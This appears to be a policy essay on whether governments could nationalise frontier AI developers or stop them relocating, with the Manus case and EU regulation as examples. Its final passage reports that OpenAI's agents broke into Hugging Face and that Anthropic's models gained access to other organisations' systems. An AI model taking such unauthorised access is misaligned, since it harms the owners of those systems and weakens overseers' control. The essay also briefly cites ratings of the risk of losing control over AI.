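His basic point about value doesn't depend on the whole sequence. A developer's market price reflects profits from models it hasn't built yet, while a government that takes it over can only be sure of getting the models that already exist. Suppose having a frontier model is worth $100 billion a year to the state, and a model's value halves every three months once development stops. The seized model would then be worth about $36 billion in total, whereas a company that stayed at the frontier would provide $100 billion in value every year.

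So far, investors have been calmer than jhallard expected. Neither the blacklisting nor the June order prevented Anthropic's share sale in November. But these measures fell well short of a takeover, and investors may have concluded that the government would not attempt one. If they did lose confidence, the damage would be greater than in the scenario, which assumed computing commitments of at most $99 billion. It would also come later, because Anthropic has about three times the cash it needs for the payments due by September 2027.

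### Would the researchers leave?

The best evidence that staff can defeat a change of control comes from OpenAI. In November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned as chief executive within five days. The threat was credible because Microsoft had the chips the employees needed to continue their work.

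Anthropic's researchers would have similar options if the government took only Anthropic, since OpenAI and Google would hire them. If it took every American developer, the researchers would have no comparable private employer in the United States and would be less likely to leave, but the government would pay about ten times as much as it would for one company.

A government could try to keep staff by paying them well. State-owned companies do not have to follow civil service pay scales, and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity company, paid its chief executive about $10 million in 2023. But a takeover at the market price would turn employees' shares into cash. If employees held a tenth of Anthropic, they would receive an average of $28 million each, and many would no longer need the job. The government could delay payment for shares that staff had not yet earned, but it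 would have to pay for the rest. High pay also has limits as a way to recruit. According to jhallard, Meta offered researchers packages worth tens of millions of dollars but by early 2026 had still not rejoined the leading developers.

Scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, accepted military secrecy out of patriotism and fear that Germany would get the bomb first. When it became clear in 1944 that Germany would not, the physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned on grounds of conscience, but hardly anyone joined him. A Chinese attack might similarly persuade AI researchers to work for the state, but a takeover that began with a dispute over domestic surveillance probably would not, because many of them would side with the company.

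Some researchers also depend on visas, and a government could favour those who work for approved employers. jhallard suspects that interfering with visas would harm the industry even more than seizing its data centres. I expect the effect would vary a lot, because a researcher from a country with no leading developer has fewer alternatives than one who could return to London or Beijing.

### Chips, automated research and denial

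A government that lost a developer's researchers might still keep its chips, which could matter more. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, assumes that computing power will continue to drive most progress. If he is right, a merely competent state team with far more chips than anyone else could eventually catch up. jhallard concedes that another developer could use seized chips immediately, whereas methods designed for one company's models are harder to transfer. But taking over Anthropic would mostly give the state leases on chips rather than ownership of them. A government that thought chips were important would do better to direct the cloud companies that own them.

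jhallard recognises that automation is a more serious challenge to his argument. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, although the scarce skill may be choosing which experiments to run. In June Anthropic argued that models were getting closer to improving themselves without human intervention, according to The Cairo Review. jhallard thinks the state could handle an AI company much like a defence contractor if the company depended on 15 executives supervising automated research instead of 200 irreplaceable researchers. A seized model would also hold its value better if it could help build its successor.

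jhallard thinks that over a longer period the government may simply wait until developers need fewer people. Developers therefore have a reason to seek legal protection now, while their staff can still walk out.

A state may also take over a developer to stop its work, if officials think a model is too dangerous to exist in private hands. They would not then see it as a failure if the company fell behind after the takeover. But a suspension order would also stop the work, at much lower cost, and a government that fears losing a developer to another country can block its departure more easily than run it. Closing one American company would also delay a dangerous capability only briefly unless other developers and other countries stopped too, since American developers were only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones in early 2026, by jhallard's estimate.

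### What oil nationalisations suggest

Governments have nationalised oil companies often enough for economists to look for patterns. In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) studied nationalisations around the world between 1960 and 2006. They first modelled repeated dealings between a government and a foreign oil company. An earlier version of the paper, *Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector*, states that the central problem is that the government cannot bind itself not to seize the company, and the company cannot bind itself to pay high taxes. When the oil price rises, the government wants a share of the windfall but cannot trust the company to keep paying it. The government may then seize the company, even though this leaves the two sides worse off in total.

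As the model predicted, governments nationalised more often when oil prices were high and when political institutions were weak. VoxEU reports that the results held whether institutions were measured by the constraints on a country's leader or by its level of democracy. They also held when the researchers compared each country only with itself at other times, which rules out lasting differences between countries as an explanation. The result for prices is less secure than the one for institutions, because the oil price is much the same for every country in a given year and its effect is hard to separate from that of other events at the time. When the price rose sharply in the 1970s, newly independent states were also asserting control over their resources and copying one another.

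The commitment problem also applies to AI. A developer whose profits suddenly multiplied would be a tempting target, and the government would have little reason to trust its promise to share them later. This gives OpenAI another reason to offer the government 5 per cent of its shares, because a shareholder benefits from a windfall without relying on such a promise. The finding on institutions suggests that a takeover would become more likely if American courts and Congress stopped constraining the president, even if AI companies were worth no more than before.

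The economics of oil apply less well to AI developers. Oil stays in the ground, and a government can hire contractors to pump it, whereas a model goes out of date. The companies in the study were also foreign, while Anthropic and OpenAI have American shareholders who vote. Host governments in the 1970s often paid only the book value of what they took. In the United States, a higher market value makes a developer more attractive to take over but raises the compensation owed by the same amount.

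### Control without ownership

These costs make soft nationalisation (growing state control over a company that stays privately owned) more likely than a formal takeover. American governments want to stay ahead of China, and competition between private developers has helped them do so. Google and Microsoft have built AI into the rest of their businesses, so it would be hard for a state to take over only the AI. Officials can also get most of what they want by combining narrower powers. They could station inspectors at a developer, as they do at nuclear plants, approve its largest training runs, or vet its customers. They could even choose its managers, as regulators did in 2008 when they replaced the heads of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac without buying out the shareholders.

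The Cairo Review predicts that government control over AI developers will grow in stages. The government would first obtain information through reports and tests, then require its permission for some training runs and releases, and later bring developers into classified work and direct part of their computing capacity. Four things could push it towards an outright takeover: a model with plainly dangerous abilities, a major advance that officials learned of too late, military dependence on a model, or a Chinese breakthrough.

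According to the Cairo Review, soft nationalisation is already under way in the United States. That claim is hard to disprove because almost any regulation could count as an example. Looking at particular decisions is more informative.

| Decision | What the government could do without ownership in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| How the military uses a model | Exclude developers that refuse its terms |
| Who gets a new model first | Help to choose, under a voluntary process |
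| Whether foreigners may use it | Demand a licence, on a disputed reading of export law |
| Whether the company may train it | Nothing specific; bills are pending |
| Who runs the company | Apply informal pressure |

The government has gained influence over access to finished models, but it has little formal say in which models a company builds or who leads the company. If it owned the company, it would decide both.

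China's government could take over a developer with far less legal difficulty, but the Cairo Review predicts that it will keep steering private companies through registration rules, state contracts and access to computing power. A seized company could lose its best engineers and fall behind even with privileged access to chips. This supports jhallard's argument, though Beijing may also see no need to own companies that already do what it asks.

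### What executives have said

Altman has been open to the idea. In remarks that Futurism reported in March 2026, shortly after OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, he said "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", but added that this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The journalist Casey Newton, however, said that Altman did not want nationalisation, at least for now, and that an agreement with the Pentagon might relieve the pressure on the whole industry.

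Alex Karp, the chief executive of the defence contractor Palantir, warned an industry audience that if companies expected to take everyone's office jobs while refusing to help the military, their technology would be nationalised. Elon Musk of xAI replied "Good point" on social media. Palantir earns much of its money from the military, so Karp's advice also suits his business. But his political reasoning is plausible, because a developer that had angered both workers and generals would have few defenders in Congress.

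### For and against a state-run project

A takeover could also start a single national AI project. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compared such a project with continued private development and an internationally agreed halt. They based their risk ratings on judgment rather than measurement. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects AI much more capable than people to cause human extinction unless development changes course.

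| Path | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Lightly regulated companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

A national project would prevent misuse better than private companies, because one organisation can apply the same safeguards everywhere and keep its models from spreading. It would carry a higher risk of war, since rivals would see it as an attempt at domination, and of bad government, since whoever controlled the project could use it to hold on to power. Barnett and Scher conclude that a national project and continued private development would both be unacceptably dangerous. Their ratings suggest that government ownership does little by itself to prevent a loss of control over AI. A state racing another state has much the same reason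 to neglect safety as a company racing its competitors.

Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the companies. It would start with a pilot project and gradually absorb the remaining frontier training runs, at sites with strong security. He argues this would be safer, more legitimate and less threatening than a project run by one company or country. He also expected frontier training to become too expensive for all but the richest companies and states. Anthropic's share sale weakens this argument, because private investors have so far been willing to pay. His security argument is stronger. When he wrote in 2024, no developer met even the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, and the fifth is meant to stop the most capable states.

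The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Adam Thierer, makes the most general case against public ownership, opposing both full ownership and government shareholdings. Thierer argues that competition is how an economy discovers which ideas work, and that officials who owned AI companies would have to decide in advance which firms and technologies deserved support. He also fears that public ownership would threaten free speech. He would rather address AI's dangers through general regulation and share its gains through broad taxes.

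Thierer's argument is convincing for ordinary products, because customers soon notice a bad one and switch. It is less convincing for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, because most of the people at risk are not its customers. But the state could deal with that danger through a licence or a suspension power, without paying $1.5 trillion for the company.

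## Moving a developer out of its home country

An American developer that fears a takeover or strict regulation could try to leave the country first. Registering the company abroad would achieve little by itself, because American law would still apply to its data centres, its bank accounts and most of its staff. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, therefore considers a complete move that would end American leverage over the company. The developer would have to take its chips, employees, money and intellectual property, especially its model weights. Redwood Research thinks the president could prevent this under existing law and probably would.

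The argument has four steps:

1. Export rules let the president keep the chips in the country.
2. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the basis of most American sanctions, lets him block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest.
3. Banks, cloud providers, shipping companies and chip makers would have to obey these orders too, so the developer would have to move almost alone.
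4. The president can use both powers without a new vote in Congress, whereas he would normally need one to take over a company.

If this is right, an American developer could lose the ability to leave the country long before the government could nationalise it. The company couldn't move in secret, because hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know about the plan. Redwood Research compares the likely uproar to the reaction if Lockheed Martin, the arms maker, announced a move to Canada.

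### Chips

Shipping a chip abroad counts as an export under the Export Administration Regulations even if the developer still owns it. The president can change the list of controlled items, and the Commerce Department can tell a single company overnight that it needs a licence, as it did with Anthropic in June.

Smuggling chips out of the country would not work on the necessary scale. Smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, but Redwood Research estimates that a frontier developer would have to move millions. At 3,000 chips per shipment, even one million would take more than 300 shipments. The companies that own the hardware Anthropic rents would also have to agree to the move, and would break the law by helping.

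A developer could instead abandon its American chips and look for others abroad, but there are too few. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems, according to an April 2026 index by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, cited in *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). An older survey, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), found that about 75 per cent of the computing power in its sample was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. These shares are approximate because the sample covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total. A developer that used a tenth of the world's computing power would need practically everything outside those two countries to replace what it had left behind.

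There are no public figures for how much of each developer's computing capacity is in the United States. Redwood Research infers that most of it is, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft have almost all their AI data centres there, but says it found no good estimates for individual developers.

The government could also stop a departed developer from buying new chips. Nearly all advanced chip factories use some American equipment or software, which lets the US government set conditions on what they make and for whom. It used this power against the Chinese technology company Huawei in 2020, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, stopped taking Huawei's orders. Huawei's revenue fell by 29 per cent the next year. The company survived, but it had a huge domestic market and a government determined to build a chip industry, and a developer that had just moved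 to Canada would have neither.

### Weights, money and staff

A developer's model weights are its easiest asset to move. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up less than six terabytes at two bytes per parameter and fit on a single large hard drive. Amazon already runs Claude in European and Asian data centres, so copies of some Claude weights are abroad, but an American company controls the hardware.

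A developer would find it harder to use its weights abroad once the government had forbidden their export. Officials would notice if a very capable model appeared abroad without a long training run, and could prosecute the executives responsible. The legal dispute over Claude Fable 5, about whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export, would not help the developer much, because sending the weights abroad transfers the model itself. American export rules also still apply to many American products after they leave the country.

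A developer could avoid export controls on its model weights by publishing them before it left, since these controls generally don't cover published software. But its competitors would then have the model too.

Money can cross borders quickly until the government blocks it. After that, the developer would lose its American bank accounts and investors, and any foreign bank with business in the United States would probably refuse to deal with it. Redwood Research expects that even paying salaries would become difficult. Anthropic would still owe its suppliers for the capacity it has committed to buy. It might also still owe American tax, because the tax code generally treats a company that re-registers abroad as American if its former shareholders still own at least 80 per cent of it.

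Staff could leave the country more easily than the company could. Redwood Research accepts that these powers probably wouldn't stop individuals from leaving with their private savings. Google DeepMind already has its headquarters in London, and former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded the French developer Mistral in 2023. A frontier developer could not prevent its staff from leaving gradually, and the government would struggle to do so.

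The US government has some control over what former employees do abroad. They can't lawfully take trade secrets or export-controlled technology with them. In October 2022 the Commerce Department also barred Americans from supporting certain Chinese chip factories without a licence, and some of those affected stopped work within days. A similar rule for AI would deter citizens more than foreign researchers, who could return to their own countries.

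Redwood Research doubts that researchers' knowledge alone is enough to compete with the companies they leave. jhallard's essay on nationalisation treats that knowledge as the main thing a government can't seize. Both views can be right, because a frontier developer needs both researchers and chips. Researchers can ruin a takeover by leaving, but they can't rebuild the company abroad without comparable computing power. Mistral's founders lacked that computing power even though they faced no American sanctions.

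### How far the emergency powers reach

IEEPA has two relevant limits. The president must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States, according to *International Emergency Economic Powers*, a copy of the statute from OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office. The next section of the Act, *Presidential authorities*, covers bank payments only to the extent that they involve a foreign interest.

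The second limit would rarely protect a departing developer, because the developer would eventually have to pay a foreign landlord, bank or subsidiary. The first limit gives it a better argument. A company that left because the Pentagon had mistreated it could argue that the cause of the emergency was American. The government would reply that the danger was a foreign state gaining authority over a frontier model. The government would probably win this point, because courts have seldom questioned a president's judgment that an emergency exists.

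The Act also exempts "information or informational materials". According to the text reproduced on CustomsMobile, the president may not use IEEPA to regulate or prohibit their export, commercial or otherwise, "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The examples listed range from films to CD-ROMs. Weights are information in a digital format, so they arguably fall within the literal wording. In 2020 two federal judges relied on the exemption when they blocked President Trump's restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app.

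Unlike videos, however, model weights work more like a machine than a publication, and nobody reads them to learn what someone thinks. The exemption also excludes certain items controlled under an older export law, and that reference is harder to interpret because Congress repealed most of the law in 2018. The Treasury has also read the exemption as excluding material that is incomplete at the time of the transaction. On that reading, a developer could take its current model abroad but could not arrange to transfer the next one.

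Even winning this point completely would help the developer very little. The exemption limits only IEEPA, so the Commerce Department could still restrict the weights under its export rules. The exemption also does not cover chips or payments for ordinary goods and services such as electricity.

The Supreme Court narrowed IEEPA on 20 February in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), holding by six votes to three that the Act does not let the president impose tariffs. Trump had relied on his power to "regulate" imports, but Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the words "cannot bear such weight" (SCOTUSblog, 2026).

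Redwood Research thinks this ruling would not protect a departing developer, because tariffs are taxes, while a ban on transactions is the sort of restriction IEEPA was meant for. The law firm Paul Weiss also reads the decision as distinguishing the power to regulate from the power to tax. They are probably right, since presidents have used IEEPA to freeze assets for decades. But Roberts also stressed that no earlier president had found a tariff power in the Act, and no president has used it to stop an American company from emigrating. A developer could use that lack of precedent to challenge a ban, particularly if officials had publicly said they wanted to punish it.

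The tariff case also shows the risk of delay. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs but paused their decisions, which kept the tariffs in force until the Supreme Court ruled, according to the Congressional Research Service. About ten months passed between the announcement of the broadest tariffs in April 2025 and the final decision. If a model's value halves every three months without further development, as in the takeover example, its weights would retain about a tenth of their value after a developer waited ten months for permission to export them.

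### Moving gradually

A company that left in one step would give officials an obvious moment to intervene. It could instead expand abroad for ordinary commercial reasons and decide later whether to leave. Redwood Research expects the government to react strongly to gradual expansion too, but that seems less certain, because the American government has approved large AI projects overseas.

The largest such projects are in the Gulf. In May 2025 OpenAI and several partners announced plans for a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised two state-backed companies, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each. That many chips would be useful, but a frontier developer would have to replace millions.

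The US government keeps considerable control over these projects because it approves the chip exports, attaches security conditions and can slow later deliveries. It also required the Emirates to promise matching investment in American data centres. A Biden administration rule, since rescinded, went further by requiring companies to keep at least half their computing power in the United States. A future administration could bring back such a rule if it suspected that developers were expanding abroad in preparation for leaving.

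Serving customers would be easier to move abroad than training. It accounts for less than a third of Anthropic's computing bill, so the company could move all of it and still do most of its computing at home. This would make it harder for the home government to interrupt Anthropic's sales, but the government could still threaten the training of the company's next model.

A developer that moved to the Gulf would also be exposed to pressure from a new government. An absolute monarchy can offer cheap energy and quick permits, but it faces fewer checks from courts or a legislature if it later changes the terms. By then the developer would have another set of data centres it couldn't move, and so less bargaining power, a pattern Vernon called the obsolescing bargain.

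### Help from an allied government

An allied democracy might be a safer destination. Britain, France or Canada could offer money, electricity, visas and a legal system the company trusted, and the June order gave them a reason to want their own frontier developer. These governments might also expect Washington to treat a move to an ally more leniently than one to a rival.

Redwood Research thinks the United States would show allies little leniency. Officials could limit the diplomatic damage by prosecuting only the executives and cutting off certain American services. The United States has pressed allied governments before, for instance to restrict chip exports to China. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, the European Union forbade European companies to comply with many of them. The French oil company Total left Iran anyway because it depended on American banks and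 investors. An AI developer that depended on American chips would be in a similar position.

The precedent is imperfect because Iran mattered less to Europe than a frontier developer might. Allies also have some leverage. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips. But cutting off supplies to protect an exiled American company would put the Netherlands' security alliance at risk, so the Dutch government would have to value the developer very highly to do it.

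The host would also need to keep paying. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of the most advanced models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. A host that could afford the first training run would need 4 to 12 times as much money for another two years later. Private investors might cover some of it, but American sanctions would keep out most of the people who now pay for frontier AI.

### Manus, a company that did move

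A home government can still have power over an AI company that has moved abroad, as China did with Manus. Manus makes an agent, a program that carries out tasks such as web research with little supervision. The company began in China, moved to Singapore and agreed to be bought by Meta. China then forced the two companies to undo the sale.

Xiao Hong founded the company behind Manus in 2022, and the product came out in March 2025. The following month, the American investment firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round. By July the company had moved its team to Singapore. According to Caixin Global (2026), it closed its Chinese social media accounts and treated employees who stayed in China as having resigned. By December it had 105 employees and more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue.

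Meta announced its purchase of Manus on 29 December 2025. Reuters put the price at more than $2 billion. Meta promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would end its operations in China. On 8 January the Chinese commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with laws and rules on export control, technology transfer, data and investment.

In March Chinese officials summoned Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, from Singapore to Beijing. They questioned the two founders about possible breaches of investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Bloomberg in *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Reuters' sources said the same. The Wall Street Journal described official advice to stay rather than a formal ban, and the commerce ministry said on 2 April that it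 was not aware of the matter, according to a Chinese lawyer's analysis published by the legal directory Chambers. No official document confirms a ban. Even advice would have been hard to ignore from the officials investigating them, though, and the reports agree that the founders were not free to return to Singapore.

On 27 April, China's planning agency announced that the office for reviewing foreign investment had prohibited the acquisition of Manus and ordered the parties to revoke it, according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). The one-sentence announcement did not name Meta or give reasons, although Manus's website already described the company as part of Meta, according to Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Meta replied that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law".

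China's investment review rules, *外商投资安全审查办法*, cover foreign investment made "directly or indirectly" in China. Officials used them to block Meta's purchase of Manus, although Manus was formally a Singaporean company. The order referred to the Manus "project", from which a lawyer writing for Chambers infers that officials treated the technology and the team as one continuous Chinese undertaking, wherever the company was registered. Chinese law allows no appeal against such a decision. Kenneth Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, thinks this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in Chinese AI under these rules.

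Meta had already put Manus's staff in its Singapore office and connected the agent to its advertising systems. The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026) reported that Meta cut Manus off from Meta's internal data at the start of June. Manus announced on 11 August that it would delete some user data created since the sale, and on 1 September it formally became independent again. The Chinese technology company Tencent and other early investors bought it back for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026).

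Manus did not have to return to China. Its investors had considered a joint venture incorporated in China, but the plan reported in August kept the company in Singapore, with Tencent as its largest but not majority shareholder. RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA*, citing the Financial Times, also reported that Beijing intended to lift the travel ban and that Xiao had told staff he would return to Singapore soon. Public reports do not show whether he and Ji have since left China.

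### Why China could reverse the sale

China had little power over Manus's assets in Singapore, but it had power over the company's founders and some of its early investors. The founders went to Beijing when officials summoned them, and the early investors who eventually bought the company back included large Chinese firms. Meta was also exposed, because it earned about $18 billion in 2024 from advertisers based in China, even though its own services are blocked there. Neither Meta nor Manus has explained why it complied, so we can only guess how much each of these pressures mattered.

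Meta, the buyer, probably bore much of the cost. It sold Manus for roughly the original price, although Manus expected its recurring revenue to stay above $300 million a year after the separation, about three times the level when Meta bought it. At the original ratio of price to revenue, Manus would have been worth about $6 billion. Some of the growth may have come from Meta's customers and support, so Meta's loss was probably smaller than that valuation suggests. Even so, a future buyer will pay less for a company that has recently left China, or will insist on Beijing's approval before completing the deal.

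Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, maintained that the order did not forbid AI companies to go abroad. The sequence of events partly supports this, since officials did not publicly object when Manus moved and acted only after an American competitor bought it. But Beijing was also considering adding AI agents to its export control list, according to the Financial Times. That would let the government stop a company like Manus before it moved.

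The Manus case is weak evidence about whether a frontier developer could leave the United States. Manus built its agent on other companies' models, including Anthropic's, rather than training frontier models. It could relocate in a few months because it had only about a hundred employees and did not need large data centres of its own. OpenAI or Anthropic could not move that quickly, which supports Redwood Research's emphasis on chips.

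An American attempt to stop a developer would also differ legally. The government would normally need grounds for an arrest to detain an executive, and the company could challenge the government's order in court. When Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell its American business, it published its reasons, and the Supreme Court heard the company's objections before upholding the law in January 2025. A developer would have more opportunity to defend itself than Manus did, though it might still lose.

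A home government can keep its claims after a company leaves, and this part of the case does carry over. An American developer could build a new headquarters, hire new staff and find foreign investors, and then learn that Washington still claimed authority over technology first developed in California. Investors would have to allow for that risk for years.

### Relocation as a bargaining threat

A numerical example shows when a threat to leave would be credible. Suppose a developer is worth $1,000 billion, and a government demand would reduce this to $800 billion. If the developer tries to leave and the government stops it, it is worth $700 billion, because it has to accept the demand and has also made enemies. The numbers in the table are all invented, but they show the difficulty of leaving separately from the cost of being abroad.

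| Situation | Chance of getting out | Value abroad | Expected value of trying to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves now, without most of its chips | 5% | $400 billion | $685 billion |
| Leaves after years of building abroad | 40% | $900 billion | $780 billion |
| The same, with strong help from a host government | 60% | $900 billion | $820 billion |

The developer should accept the government's demand in the first two situations and leave only in the third. In the first, the developer would be worth more if the government blocked its move than if the move succeeded, so its threat to leave would not be credible.

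In this example, years of foreign expansion make the developer's threat to leave nearly credible, and a determined host government makes it fully so. But the developer has to reveal the threat to bargain with it, and officials can then restrict chip exports or demand a veto over relocation like the one they hold at US Steel. Preparing quietly would give the developer a better chance of leaving, but it would win no concessions in the meantime.

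Founders might leave even at a large financial loss if they thought staying would make them complicit in something terrible. Anthropic's founders hold most of the votes and have already refused the Pentagon at considerable risk. This makes a threat to leave from them somewhat more believable than it appears from the table, though it doesn't give them any more chips.

Short of moving the whole company, a developer can more plausibly threaten to build its next data centre abroad or hire more researchers in London, or warn that staff who object to a demand will leave. Any of these would deprive the United States of some investment or talent without the company having to move. Such threats might win better terms on a permit or a tax, but they are unlikely to make a president give up a demand he considers essential to national security. A threat to move the whole company is currently no more likely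 to do so.

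## Threats to leave Europe and California

Frontier developers that have talked of leaving the European Union (EU) or California have almost always stayed, although they have fairly often kept individual products out of Europe. These threats should be more believable than threats to leave the United States, because a developer can drop a foreign market or move its headquarters to another American state far more easily, leaving its chips and most of its staff where they are.

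### OpenAI's remark and its retreat

On 24 May 2023, Sam Altman said that OpenAI could "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then a draft (Perrigo, 2023). The EU's industry commissioner, Thierry Breton, called this attempted blackmail (Malay Mail, 2023). Two days after his remark, Altman tweeted that OpenAI had "no plans to leave". He had also told Reuters that he'd heard the draft was "going to get pulled back" (DW, 2023). Members of the European Parliament denied this, and one who had worked on the law said that systems unable to meet basic requirements were not fit for the European market (The Decoder, 2023).

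OpenAI had already changed ChatGPT to regain access to a European market. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. Since OpenAI made these changes to return to one country, it is unlikely to leave all 27 in the EU.

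Lawmakers softened parts of the Act before agreeing on it in December 2023. For example, it doesn't treat every general-purpose model as high-risk, a classification OpenAI had lobbied against since 2022. But the Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, including OpenAI's largest. The main late push for weaker rules came from France, Germany and Italy, which preferred codes of conduct to binding duties. France and Germany wanted to protect their own developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Lobbying by European governments and by companies that were staying in Europe explains the changes better than Altman's threat to leave, which he withdrew within two days.

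### Products held back from Europe

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI policy research institute GovAI, provides the best evidence on delayed and withheld models. It examined 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to their US release, the companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of the models in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, usually data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delays, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

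The figure of 56 may be too high, because GovAI relied on public sources and companies would rather blame a regulator than admit that a product wasn't ready. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) notes that technology companies increasingly cite EU rules when they postpone a launch. Still, the UK has broadly similar data protection law and fewer delays. GovAI attributes the difference to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance.

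Europeans have rarely had to wait for the best model. GovAI's data shows one exception, the web version of Claude 3 Opus, which reached the EU 71 days late while it was the highest-ranked model. European developers could still build on the model from the first day. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU. GovAI suggests that American security policy, which took Claude Fable 5 offline in June, may now be a bigger obstacle for Europeans than regulation.

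Meta delayed or withheld about 26 per cent of its models in the EU, the highest rate of the four. In July 2024 it announced that it would withhold from the EU a version of Llama that handles images and sound as well as text, because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model*. Meta gives Llama away, so it lost little revenue by withholding the model, and it continued to sell advertising in Europe.

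Apple's dispute with the European Commission is a good test of whether withholding a product works as pressure, although Apple is not a frontier developer. In June 2026 Apple said it would not bring its new assistant, Siri AI, to iPhones and iPads in the EU (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). The Digital Markets Act, a competition law for very large platforms, requires Apple to give rival assistants similar access to these devices. Apple says this would endanger users' privacy and that regulators rejected all its proposals for a safer arrangement.

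Europeans can use Siri AI on Macs, where Apple doesn't face the same requirement, so the law does seem to be the reason for the delay. The Commission replied that withholding the assistant was solely Apple's decision, according to iDNES.cz's *Chytřejší Siri s AI se v Evropě zatím odkládá*. Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman believes Apple hopes frustrated customers will turn against the EU's approach, SMARTmania's *Na Siri AI si uživatelé v Evropě počkají nekonečně dlouho* reported. His best case for a European launch is late March 2027, according to Heute's *Apple-KI*. Apple can keep waiting as long as Europeans still buy iPhones without the assistant.

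A government may change a law after a company withdraws a product, but this can take years. Google closed Google News in Spain in December 2014 because a new law required it to pay publishers. It returned in June 2022, after Spain replaced the rule when it implemented an EU directive. Google News carried no advertising, so Google lost little by waiting, and the directive would have required Spain to revise its law whether or not Google had left.

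### The code Meta refused to sign

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that shows developers of general-purpose models how to meet the AI Act's duties on transparency, copyright and safety. Meta refused to sign it. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act (Kroet, 2025). OpenAI had already said it would sign, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Anthropic and Google later signed as well, while xAI accepted only the safety chapter.

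Meta did not leave Europe, and the Act binds it with or without the code. Because it refused to sign the code, it must show compliance in some other way. Its refusal goes against the prediction that developers prefer definite duties to open-ended ones, since the code is considerably more specific than the statute. Meta may have thought the code imposed too many definite duties, or expected the Commission to enforce the statute gently.

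The Commission kept the code as it was and declined a request from Mistral and other European companies to delay the Act by two years. In November 2025 it did propose postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, but not the duties for general-purpose models. Both European companies and the American government had been pressing for relief, so exit threats probably had little influence on this proposal.

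### What the Commission can do now

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the EU market, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The evaluation unit had only 36 staff when these powers began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

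The Commission first used its powers on OpenAI and Anthropic, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models gained access to the systems of three other organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the EU's AI Office found these insufficient and sent requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests cover security, outside testing and the monitoring of models in use. In November the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen admitted that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press and said that investigations could follow (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

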